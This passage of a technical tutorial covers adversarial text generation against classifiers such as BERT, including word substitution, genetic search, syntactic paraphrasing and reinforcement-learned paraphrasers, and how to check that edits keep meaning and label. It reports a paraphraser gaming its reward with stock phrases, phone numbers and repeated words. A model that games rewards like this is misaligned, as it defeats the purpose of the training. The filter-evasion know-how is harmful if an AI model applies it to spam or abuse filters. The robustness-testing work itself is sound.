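| Movie review sentences | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News articles, by topic | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB movie reviews | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

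The attack needs roughly five to eight queries per word of text. The fake-news classifier held up best, partly because the attack could easily make real articles look fake to it but had little success making fake articles look real. An average over both labels hides this difference, so testers should report success separately for each label.

Much of the drop in accuracy comes from choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on movie review sentences and 80.8% on news articles.

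The filters let through several kinds of bad edit. A word with several senses may be replaced by a synonym for the wrong sense, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The part-of-speech check also failed on "biking", which can be a noun or a verb, and allowed "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Other edits are harmless in one task but change the correct label in another. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a movie review is positive, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from "a kid with red hat is running". Two judges labelled 100 attacked movie review sentences and gave 92% of them the original label. But the attack succeeds far less often under stricter checks of meaning and grammar.

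### Searching with a population of edits

A greedy search can miss edits that work only in combination. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps many edited versions of the text and combines them.

The search starts with 60 copies of the original and changes one word in each. The program picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds the 8 nearest neighbours within a maximum distance. It uses a language model to select the 4 that best fit the surrounding words, then chooses the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. If none of the 60 versions changes the prediction, the program keeps the best one and replaces the others. To make each replacement, it draws two parents at random from the current versions, favouring better ones, takes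 each word from one parent or the other at random, and changes one more word. The search stops after 20 generations or when it would have to change more than 20% of the words.

Suppose one version in the earlier example had "riveting", another had "terrific", and neither changed the prediction. A child could inherit both words. The population also keeps alternatives that a greedy search would discard at its first choice. But each generation needs up to about 240 queries, because the program tries up to 4 candidates for each of 60 versions.

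Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, on 1,000 IMDB reviews that it had labelled correctly. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search using the same word-changing step succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words. On sentence pairs from SNLI, where the attack could edit only the second sentence, the success rate was 70%. Those second sentences average nine words, so the attack had few words to change.

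Twenty volunteers labelled reviews altered by the attack, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how similar each review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. Readers apparently noticed the changes but could still tell whether a review was positive or negative.

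Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than the genetic search on IMDB, 99.7% against 97.0%. But their figures for the genetic search are identical to those in its own paper, which used a different LSTM and shortened the reviews to 100 words, so the comparison doesn't show which search is better.

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by running TextFooler and a later genetic search with the same word embeddings, filters and limit of 50 candidates per word. The genetic search succeeded on 86.9% of short movie reviews, compared with TextFooler's 67.7%, but needed 512 queries per review instead of 52. On financial news sentences it succeeded on 76.1%, compared with 50.9%. When many queries are feasible, the genetic search therefore gives a better estimate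 of how many texts have a damaging edit that passes a given set of filters.

Both searches need confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that works when the classifier returns only a label. It replaces words at up to 30% of positions with random synonyms until the label changes. It then puts original words back, starting with those that best restore the meaning, for as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm refines the result. Because the search starts from a text that already fools the classifier, it needs no score to guide its first steps.

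Testers can run these searches with *TextAttack* (2020), an open-source library, instead of programming them. It includes the genetic search as a recipe that lists each setting and filter separately, so a tester can change one and keep the others. It also has a recipe for TextFooler, which likewise tries 50 neighbours per word and never changes the same word twice.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

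Researchers still compare word-substitution attacks on fine-tuned BERT, a model from 2018. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared a new genetic search, GAversary, with two earlier attacks. One, BAE, hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The other, A2T, uses gradients to rank the words, so it needs few queries.

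| Attack on fine-tuned BERT | Movie reviews: accuracy after attack (84.2% before) | Words changed | Queries | AG News: accuracy after attack (95.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% |

GAversary did the most damage, but it changed the most words and had no filter for part of speech or similarity of meaning. In one review it replaced "figures" in "figures from the real-life story" with "numerals", and "dramatic" with "whopping". BAE changed a "powerful" film into a "short" one, which fits the context but has a different meaning. All three attacks also replaced names, for example "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Nobody checked how many of the edits were valid, so the ranking may partly reflect how freely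 each attack changed the meaning.

In *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025) report an attack that did even more damage, lowering the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT on AG News from 94.2% to 6.7% while changing only 8.6% of the words. An earlier attack that also uses BERT to suggest replacements lowered it to 10.6% and changed 15.4% of the words. This is weak evidence that the new attack is better, because the new attack needs gradients and the researchers assessed meaning only with an automatic similarity score. They also removed stop words and reduced words to their root forms when preparing the texts. If the edited texts stayed in that form, they were not sentences that a user would write.

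In these papers, BERT models that started with about the same accuracy on AG News had accuracies from 6.7% to 82.9% after attack. The attacks differ in which candidate edits they consider, what they filter out and how long they search, so readers can learn little about a classifier from its accuracy after an attack unless the tester also reports these settings.

### Rewriting a sentence to a chosen structure

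Like SEARs, word substitution reveals little about how a classifier handles changes in sentence structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a paraphraser meant to rewrite a given sentence in a given grammatical structure.

Training the network required many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. The researchers used more than 50 million pairs, made by translating the Czech side of a Czech–English corpus into English and pairing each result with the English sentence already there. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, then labelled both sentences in each pair. During training, the network received the first sentence and the structure of the second, and learned to produce the second. The researchers also used each pair in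 reverse.

A full parse is a tree that divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. Users can't easily write one for every paraphrase, so they give a template with only the top two levels. The template for "She drove home" describes a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP). A second network expands the template into a full parse that suits the input, and SCPN generates a sentence to match. Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

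Iyyer and colleagues tested the paraphrases on LSTM classifiers for two tasks. One was classifying the sentiment of movie review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The other was entailment, which means deciding how two sentences are related. For this task they used SICK, a collection of short, simple sentence pairs, and paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. For each example they produced ten paraphrases with SCPN, using ten templates, and ten by plain back-translation. They counted an example as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. To measure validity, they had three workers label each of 100 adversarial paraphrases from each method.

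| Task | Generator | Examples broken | Valid paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Entailment (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

SCPN broke about twice as many sentiment examples as back-translation, and more of its paraphrases were valid. On entailment it broke two-thirds more examples, but slightly fewer of its paraphrases were valid. Changing the sentence structure still has the advantage after a rough correction for invalid paraphrases. Multiplying the share of examples broken by the share of paraphrases that were valid gives SCPN 32% against 14% for back-translation on sentiment, and 26% against 17% on entailment.

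The breakage figures are shares of all held-out examples, including those the classifier got wrong before any edit, so they understate the attack success rate as defined earlier. The sentiment classifier's test accuracy was 83.1%. If it was about as accurate on these examples, SCPN succeeded on roughly half of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

SCPN writes its ten paraphrases without feedback from the classifier. The tester then submits them and counts the failures, which takes ten queries and needs only the predicted labels. A search that used the classifier's scores to choose templates might find more failures.

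SCPN typically fails by forcing a sentence into a structure that doesn't suit it. When the template called for a question, "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" SCPN can also lose part of the content. It cut a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" down to the part about the style. This is a serious fault when testing a sentiment classifier, since the lost words may be the ones that express the verdict. Filters for shared words and similar meaning removed the worst output, but workers who rated 100 of the filtered paraphrases still judged 18.3% not to be paraphrases and another 19.3% to be ungrammatical. Back-translation did about as well, at 17.7% and 17.3%. SCPN also followed the requested template only about half the time, so a tester who wants to know which structures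 cause errors should parse the output instead of relying on the template.

### Training a paraphraser to fool the classifier

A paraphraser can also learn from the classifier's mistakes through reinforcement learning, as in two papers from 2024. The paraphraser rewrites a text, a formula gives the rewrite a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward rewrites more likely. The formula has to give higher rewards to rewrites that make the classifier's prediction worse, but not to those that do so by changing the meaning.

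Roth and colleagues took a paraphraser based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and trained it with a reward proportional to the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, up to a limit. The reward is zero if the rewrite breaks any of several constraints. The probability that the rewrite contradicts the original, as estimated by a second model, must be below 0.2. The two texts must also have similar sentence embeddings and be within 30 characters of each other in length, and the rewrite must pass a check for acceptable English. A separate penalty discourages the paraphraser from writing very differently than it did before this training, which helps keep its sentences coherent.

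With these settings, the reward reaches its maximum once the classifier's confidence falls by about 0.29, so a rewrite that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.65 earns the same reward as one that changes the prediction. To attack a text, the trained paraphraser writes 48 versions, and the attack succeeds if at least one meets the constraints and changes the predicted label.

Roth and colleagues attacked two classifiers from 2019, smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Training raised the attack's success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on short movie reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news sentences. The higher rates come from the best of three training runs, chosen on separate validation data, and results varied widely between runs. The paper's text gives its best results as 61.9% and 82.0%, lower than the figures in its table.

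Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% of the movie reviews, with 52 queries per review. The strongest word-level attack, which could also insert and delete words, succeeded on 93.9% with 976 queries per review. The trained paraphraser needs 48 queries per text, not counting those used in training. Each pass through the 2,972 training reviews takes at least one query per review, and training ran for up to 100 passes. The method is therefore worthwhile only for a tester who will attack many texts with the same paraphraser.

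During training, the paraphraser learned to earn the reward without paraphrasing. It put words such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end of a review, which softens the verdict and lowers the classifier's confidence. It also cut sentences short, inserted phone numbers and repeated "and" until it reached the maximum length. Roth and colleagues added the length limit and banned contrast phrases at the start and end of a rewrite unless the original had one there.

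After the ban, the trained paraphraser could no longer use the listed phrases, but it kept using the same strategy. It added "but there is something" to the end of a complaint about a film's "unlikable characters", and used the same ending in version after version. A phrase that works on many texts resembles a SEAR and may point to a real weakness in the classifier. But a reader could reasonably take "but there is something" as a hint of praise, so the classifier isn't clearly wrong to change its label.

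Human judgements confirm that the constraints were too weak. Three of the researchers compared rewrites of 41 financial sentences with their originals, without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. The trained paraphraser kept the correct label in 59% of cases and the strongest word-level attack in 50%. The untrained paraphraser always kept it but rarely fooled the classifier. Some failures appear even in the paper's chosen examples. For a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, Roth and colleagues present "How does one find Rider College?" as a successful rewrite of "Where does one find Rider College?". The original asks for a place and the rewrite asks for directions or a method, so the correct label has arguably changed.

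Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, use a different reward:

r = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × MI,

where p is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. MI, for mutual implication, is the average of two probabilities from an entailment model: that the rewrite follows from the original, and that the original follows from the rewrite. They prefer this to comparing embeddings, because a common embedding-based measure finds "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" very similar, although neither implies the other.

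This reward adds the scores for the two goals, whereas Roth and colleagues give no reward to a rewrite that breaks a constraint. A rewrite that completely fools the classifier but is unrelated to the original still gets 0.5, about as much as an exact copy that the classifier labels confidently and correctly. After training, Kassem and Saad therefore discard rewrites with an MI below 0.5.

Their paraphraser, TPRL, is based on FLAN-T5, a later version of T5. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on paraphrase pairs with little overlap in wording and word order, to teach it to make large changes. The table shows how accurately two fine-tuned classifiers labelled the texts that each method produced. Each method has its own set of texts, so these figures are not accuracies after attack. The last column gives the share of movie review rewrites that kept the original sentiment, as judged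 by a majority vote of three annotators.

| Generator | BERT-base accuracy | DeBERTa-v3-large accuracy | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 69.4% | 74.8% | 51.5% |
| Rewriting in another style | 30.6% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| The same paraphraser without reinforcement learning | 64.4% | 63.4% | – |
| TPRL | 34.8% | 34.7% | 72% |

Rewrites produced with reinforcement learning nearly halved the classifiers' accuracy. Rewriting in another style lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but two-thirds of its sampled rewrites had changed the sentiment, so many of the apparent errors were probably correct answers. The validity figures come from only 31 to 36 rewrites per method. SCPN's 51.5% is well below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues found on sentences from the same collection, which shows how much such figures depend on the sample and the judges.

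TPRL changes sentences more freely than word substitution can, but it sometimes changes their meaning too. One review ended by praising *The Bourne Identity* as proof that "a fresh take is always possible". In TPRL's version, "the identity of bourne" proves "that you dont need to reinvent the wheel". The review is still favourable, but the title is garbled and the reason for the praise is nearly reversed.

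### Choosing a generator

TextFooler is the simplest choice for a first test of a classifier that returns confidence scores. A genetic search with the same filters gives a harsher test but takes more computation. Neither method tests whether the classifier depends on sentence structure, so a tester should also use a generator that rewrites whole sentences. SCPN does this without training against the classifier, and a prompted large language model can now do the same. Training a paraphraser makes sense for repeated tests of one classifier, if people read samples of its output both during training and at the end.

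| Generator | Access needed | Unit edited | Queries | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs | Label only | One word or phrase, by a rule for many texts | One per paraphrase, then one per text that a candidate rule edits | Changes prepositions or tense |
| TextFooler | Confidence scores | Single words | About 5 to 8 per word of text, against BERT | Picks a synonym for the wrong sense; breaks grammar |
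| Genetic search (Alzantot and colleagues) | Confidence scores | Single words, in combination | Up to about 240 per generation, for at most 20 generations | Accumulates changes that readers notice |
| SCPN | Label only | Sentence structure | 10 per text | Drops content; forces an unsuitable structure |
| Trained paraphraser (Roth and colleagues) | Confidence scores in training, then label only | Whole sentence | 48 per text, plus thousands in training | Adds stock phrases that shift the verdict |

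## Checking that an edit kept the meaning and the label

All of these generators sometimes change what a text means, so a tester has to check the edits before counting a changed prediction as an error. It is best to check the meaning and the correct label separately, because an edit can keep one and change the other.

### When meaning and label come apart

Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but "wherefore" was much more common centuries ago, so the correct label may change from Modern to Early Modern. If it does, the classifier is right to change its answer.

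In sentiment tests, edits often change the meaning but keep the correct label. One review in their data praises the film *Possession* because its director "makes language sexy". TextFooler, the greedy word-substitution attack, changed this to "assumes language sultry" and the title to "property". The result barely makes sense, but a reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film. BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which was a mistake even though the edit was not a paraphrase.

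To show that a classifier made a mistake, a tester only needs the edit to keep the correct label. To show that the classifier is oversensitive to paraphrase, the tester also needs the edit to keep the meaning. The meaning must also stay the same when the tester compares predictions on an unlabelled text and its edited version, because nobody has established the correct label of either. Nie points out that there is no precise and objective definition of "meaning", so in practice an edit counts as keeping the meaning if enough judges say it does.

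### Four constraints on an edit

Morris and colleagues group the conditions that attacks try to meet into four constraints. For each constraint, they show an edit of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | Edit that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
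| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect that somebody altered the text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last edit is suspicious because the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806.

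Few tests need all four constraints. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. A limit on changed characters suits attacks that use misspellings, but not paraphrases. Non-suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. The list has no separate constraint for the correct label, because attacks usually rely on the semantics constraint to preserve it. The "wherefore" example shows why a tester should check the label separately.

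### Putting the question to people

Researchers have often asked judges how similar two texts are. This can overstate how well an edit keeps the meaning, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning is different. Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They showed the passages side by side in random order, highlighted the differences and collected ten answers per pair. They propose that an edit should pass if its average score is at least 4 ("agree").

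On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the same option, so one or two judges per pair are too few. Morris and colleagues also recommend mixing in easy pairs with known answers and rejecting the work of judges who get them wrong.

To check the label, judges should label the edited text without seeing the original, which might influence their answer. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of attacked texts for five language tasks, used a strict version of this check. Workers first had to label at least 85% of 20 unedited examples correctly. Five of them then labelled each edited text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Testers should also mix in unedited texts, because people mislabel some unedited texts too.

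Judges can check grammar by comparing the two versions and saying whether the edit introduced errors. They can check non-suspicion by reading a shuffled mix of real and edited texts and guessing which ones a computer altered.

### What automatic checks miss

An attack may try hundreds of candidate edits on one text, so software has to do most of the filtering. People can then check the edits that succeed.

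Word embeddings are the usual first filter. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well embedding similarity separates good synonyms from bad replacements, using AG News articles that TextFooler had attacked. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, similarity scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, which these embeddings are designed to keep apart. It scored only 0.63 at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong one, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", it scored 0.43, so these tended to look more similar to the original than true synonyms did. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours edits that break the grammar.

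Many of the candidates that reach this filter are bad. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler changed, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for the wrong sense. Another attack, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet, but it used a synonym for the right sense for only 20% of the 26,600 words it swapped. These counts somewhat understate how many replacements are acceptable, because a program chose the sense of each word and a replacement can fit its context without WordNet listing it as a synonym.

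Sentence embeddings don't make up for these errors. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered a sentence's similarity to the original about as much as replacing them with synonyms did. Replacing them with random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings almost regardless of what the other words mean.

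Entailment models can catch contradictions, but a rewrite can lose information without contradicting the original. For example, one report said that net sales fell "to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". A rewrite that passed the contradiction check of Roth and colleagues said that they "were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59". The rewrite cuts off the second figure and no longer clearly describes a fall. Requiring each text to follow from the other is stricter and should catch more omissions.

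Grammar checkers miss many errors that attacks introduce. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, a free checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), people said that 40.6% of attacked texts contained new grammatical errors, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

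### Language models as judges of equivalence

A tester can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) filters paraphrases with a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, using a prompt that ends with "Be strict." The researchers tested the model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). A model could do well across that range and still miss one wrong word in an otherwise identical sentence.

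*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives more relevant evidence, because it tested a judge on the output of attacks. Two people and the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, assessed 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, though none of these figures is high. The judge was also one of the models under attack. The researchers looked for favouritism in how it judged hallucinations (false statements by a model), but that check doesn't rule out favouritism in how it judged equivalence.

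Two other tests used model answers instead of edited sentences. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), Qwen2.5 models scored lists of five answers by grouping those with the same meaning. Their scores matched those of two experts exactly on 66% of 100 lists and were within one point on 91%. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. When they disagreed, the smaller judge was usually stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings. A judge this strict would discard many of the freely reworded sentences that sentence-level generators are meant to produce, so the tester would underestimate how fragile the classifier is.

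A language model is probably the best automatic filter available, but testers should check its accuracy on edits that fooled their own classifier. As with the filter for SEARs, its mistakes may be concentrated among the edits that change the classifier's prediction. A language model that judges 95% of ordinary paraphrases correctly may judge a much smaller share of successful attacks correctly.

### TextFooler with stricter filters

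Morris and colleagues measured how much of an attack's success depends on loose filters. They first had judges rate how well 100 successful edits kept the original meaning, for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits against BERT averaged 3.28 out of 5, and edits by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues against an LSTM averaged 2.70, both well below the cut-off of 4. In one of TextFooler's edits, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When judges had to tell TextFooler's edited movie review sentences from real ones, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

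The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which searches the same way as TextFooler but has stricter filters. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum similarity between word embeddings at 0.9. They then generated edits at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

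The table gives the results against BERT on four of the five datasets. The last three columns show TFAdjusted's success rate after the researchers removed one of its filters.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Attack success rate, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | No word filter | No sentence filter | No grammar filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
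| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Movie review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

The threshold on word embeddings mattered most. Without it, the attack on IMDB was as successful as before. The grammar filter made almost no difference, partly because it missed many errors.

The strict thresholds that lowered the figure from 85.0% to 13.9% also reject good substitutions, so 13.9% probably understates how often some acceptable substitution would fool BERT. Some of the edits that pass are still poor. One replaced "Skip the film" with "Skip the films", which changed BERT's label for a negative review to positive. Chiang and Lee report that TFAdjusted often changes only the form of a word in this way, frequently breaking the grammar. Its reported rate of 0% new grammatical errors counts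 only errors that LanguageTool detects.

Morris and colleagues also compared the two search methods under equal constraints, using movie review sentences. With TextFooler's original filters, the genetic search had a success rate of 95.0% and the greedy search 91.1%. (The same paper's main results give TextFooler 86.6% on this dataset.) With the strict filters, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search was slightly better both times but needed more than 40 times as many queries. Tightening the filters lowered the success rate of each search by about 80 percentage points, whereas switching between searches changed it by less than 4. TextFooler's higher reported success therefore came from looser filters, not a better search.

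### How often readers keep the original label

TextFooler looks much better when judged by whether its edits keep the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about the output of nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, across three collections of reviews. Participants labelled texts shown on their own and guessed whether a computer had altered them. They then compared other edited texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

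| Attack | How it works | Original label kept | Meaning kept (1–4) | Suspected as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Words suggested by a language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
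| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | Words suggested by a language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Words suggested by a language model | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| Unedited texts | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

People gave texts edited by the first four attacks their recorded label about as often as they did unedited texts. But none of the four attacks had an average meaning rating of 3, which stood for "almost". The gap was clearest for the Kuleshov attack, which kept 86.8% of labels but had a meaning rating of only 2.09. This is how Jin and colleagues could find that 92% of TextFooler's edits kept the label while Morris and colleagues found that its edits typically failed to keep the meaning.

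BAE and CLARE did worst because words that fit the context can easily change the correct label. With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to chance, so an error on one of their texts is weak evidence about the classifier.

Overall, participants gave a different label to 28.1% of edited texts and 11.2% of unedited texts, so the edits added about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with few and many changed words in equal proportions, so the overall rate may differ from what the attacks produce in normal use. They found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people kept the label, which suggests that limiting the number of changed words is not enough to make the edits valid.

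The study's other conclusions include a doubtful one, that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it had no errors. People suspected 44.6% of the "yes" texts and 73.0% of the "no" texts. Read this way, the results show that grammatical errors make readers more suspicious, as one would expect.

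### Adversarial GLUE's 90%

Wang and colleagues state that around 90% of the examples that attacks generated for their benchmark either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. Their own breakdown doesn't support such a high figure. These are the averages for five word-level attacks on movie review sentences:

| Reason for removal | Share of generated examples |
|---|---|
| Did not also fool the other test models | 61.5% |
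| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Fewer than four of five annotators agreed | 8.1% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

Most of the removed examples were dropped because they fooled only some of the models, which does not show whether they were valid. Only about 22% of the examples reached the annotators, who rejected just over half of those.

Some of the texts in this half are valid too. In a separate check, individual workers labelled 89.2% of unedited sentences correctly. If their mistakes are independent, about 9% of unedited sentences would also fail the rule that four out of five workers must choose the right label. So for these attacks, probably somewhat under half of the examples people saw had a wrong or unclear label, rather than 90%.

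Human filtering also let some bad examples through. In one that the paper prints from the finished benchmark, the task is to decide whether two questions are equivalent. The attack changed "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which matches the age in the other question. The benchmark still labels the pair "not equivalent", so a model that answers "equivalent" is marked wrong.

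### Adversaries who don't need natural text

Some adversaries, like the people in the earlier example who share an illegal document, have no reason to care whether a text looks natural, so a high suspicion rate is not evidence that their attacks would fail.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that most harmful text has to work on a person after it gets past the filter. Abuse fails if readers no longer recognize it as abuse, and odd wording in a phishing email may put the recipient on guard. But they don't apply this to every case, and they recommend that researchers choose criteria to suit the threat.

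The objection weakens the case for non-suspicion and grammaticality much more than the case for validity. A spam message can be clumsy, but it must still make its offer. If an edit removes the offer, the message may no longer be spam, in which case a filter that passes it has made no mistake. Developers looking for bugs should prefer natural edits, which are more like what users write. But they shouldn't reject every awkward edit, since participants also suspected a fifth of the genuine reviews.

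### Correcting a success rate for invalid edits

Many papers report a success rate for the whole test set and a validity rate from a small human study. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough corrected success rate. This is how we estimated earlier that SCPN used valid paraphrases to break about 32% of sentiment examples (0.418 × 0.771 ≈ 0.32).

The two rates count different things, however. An example is broken if at least one of its ten paraphrases fools the classifier, while validity is a share of individual paraphrases. If an example has two adversarial paraphrases and one is invalid, the other may still be a real error. Suppose every broken example had exactly k adversarial paraphrases, each valid with probability v independently of the others. The chance that at least one is valid would be

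1 − (1 − v)^k.

With v = 0.771 and k = 2, this is 95%, and the corrected figure is 40% instead of 32%. In practice, paraphrases of the same sentence often share a flaw, so having several helps less than calculated.

Mistakes by the judges also make the correction too large. If they matched the recorded label on only 88.8% of unedited texts, as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a measured validity of 77.1% would correspond to a true validity of about 87%, and the estimate would rise to 36%. With 100 paraphrases in the human study, the validity rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, which puts the estimate between 29% and 36% before any adjustment for the judges' mistakes. Since the judges checked only the label, the share of examples on which a true paraphrase fools the classifier could be lower than any of these figures.

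Correcting for validity can change which attack looks stronger. On financial news, the strongest word-level attack succeeded 91.2% of the time, and the trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues succeeded 88.1% of the time. With the validity rates given earlier, the corrected figures are about 46% and 52%. The human study was too small to be confident that the order has changed. The paraphraser also found an average of 27.6 successful rewrites per sentence, so many sentences whose sampled rewrite was invalid may have had another that was valid.

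A tester who can run the attack can avoid most of this guesswork. Judges check each successful edit, and if they reject one, the search resumes on that text until it finds an edit they accept or runs out of candidates. The attack success rate then counts a text as a success only if the judges accepted an edit of it.

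## Testing with negation

Adding "not" to a text can reverse its correct label or leave it unchanged, depending on where the word goes. A tester who uses negation therefore has to determine the correct label before running the classifier.

An irrelevant negation adds a negated statement that has nothing to do with the label, such as "and false is not true", so the prediction should stay the same. A negated rewording uses a negative word to say the same thing, as when "failed" becomes "did not succeed", and the prediction should stay the same if the meaning does. A reversal denies the claim, as when "good" becomes "not good", and the prediction should change if the correct label does.

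The table applies all three edits to one invented review, "The film held my attention". Its correct label is positive. The last three columns show the outputs of three imaginary classifiers, all of which label the original correctly.

| Edit | Edited review | Correct label | Treats any "not" as negative | Ignores "not" | Always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant negation | The film held my attention. I did not see it in 3D. | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Positive | Positive |
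| Negated rewording | The film did not lose my attention. | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) | Positive |
| Reversal | The film did not hold my attention. | Negative | Negative | Positive (wrong) | Positive (wrong) |

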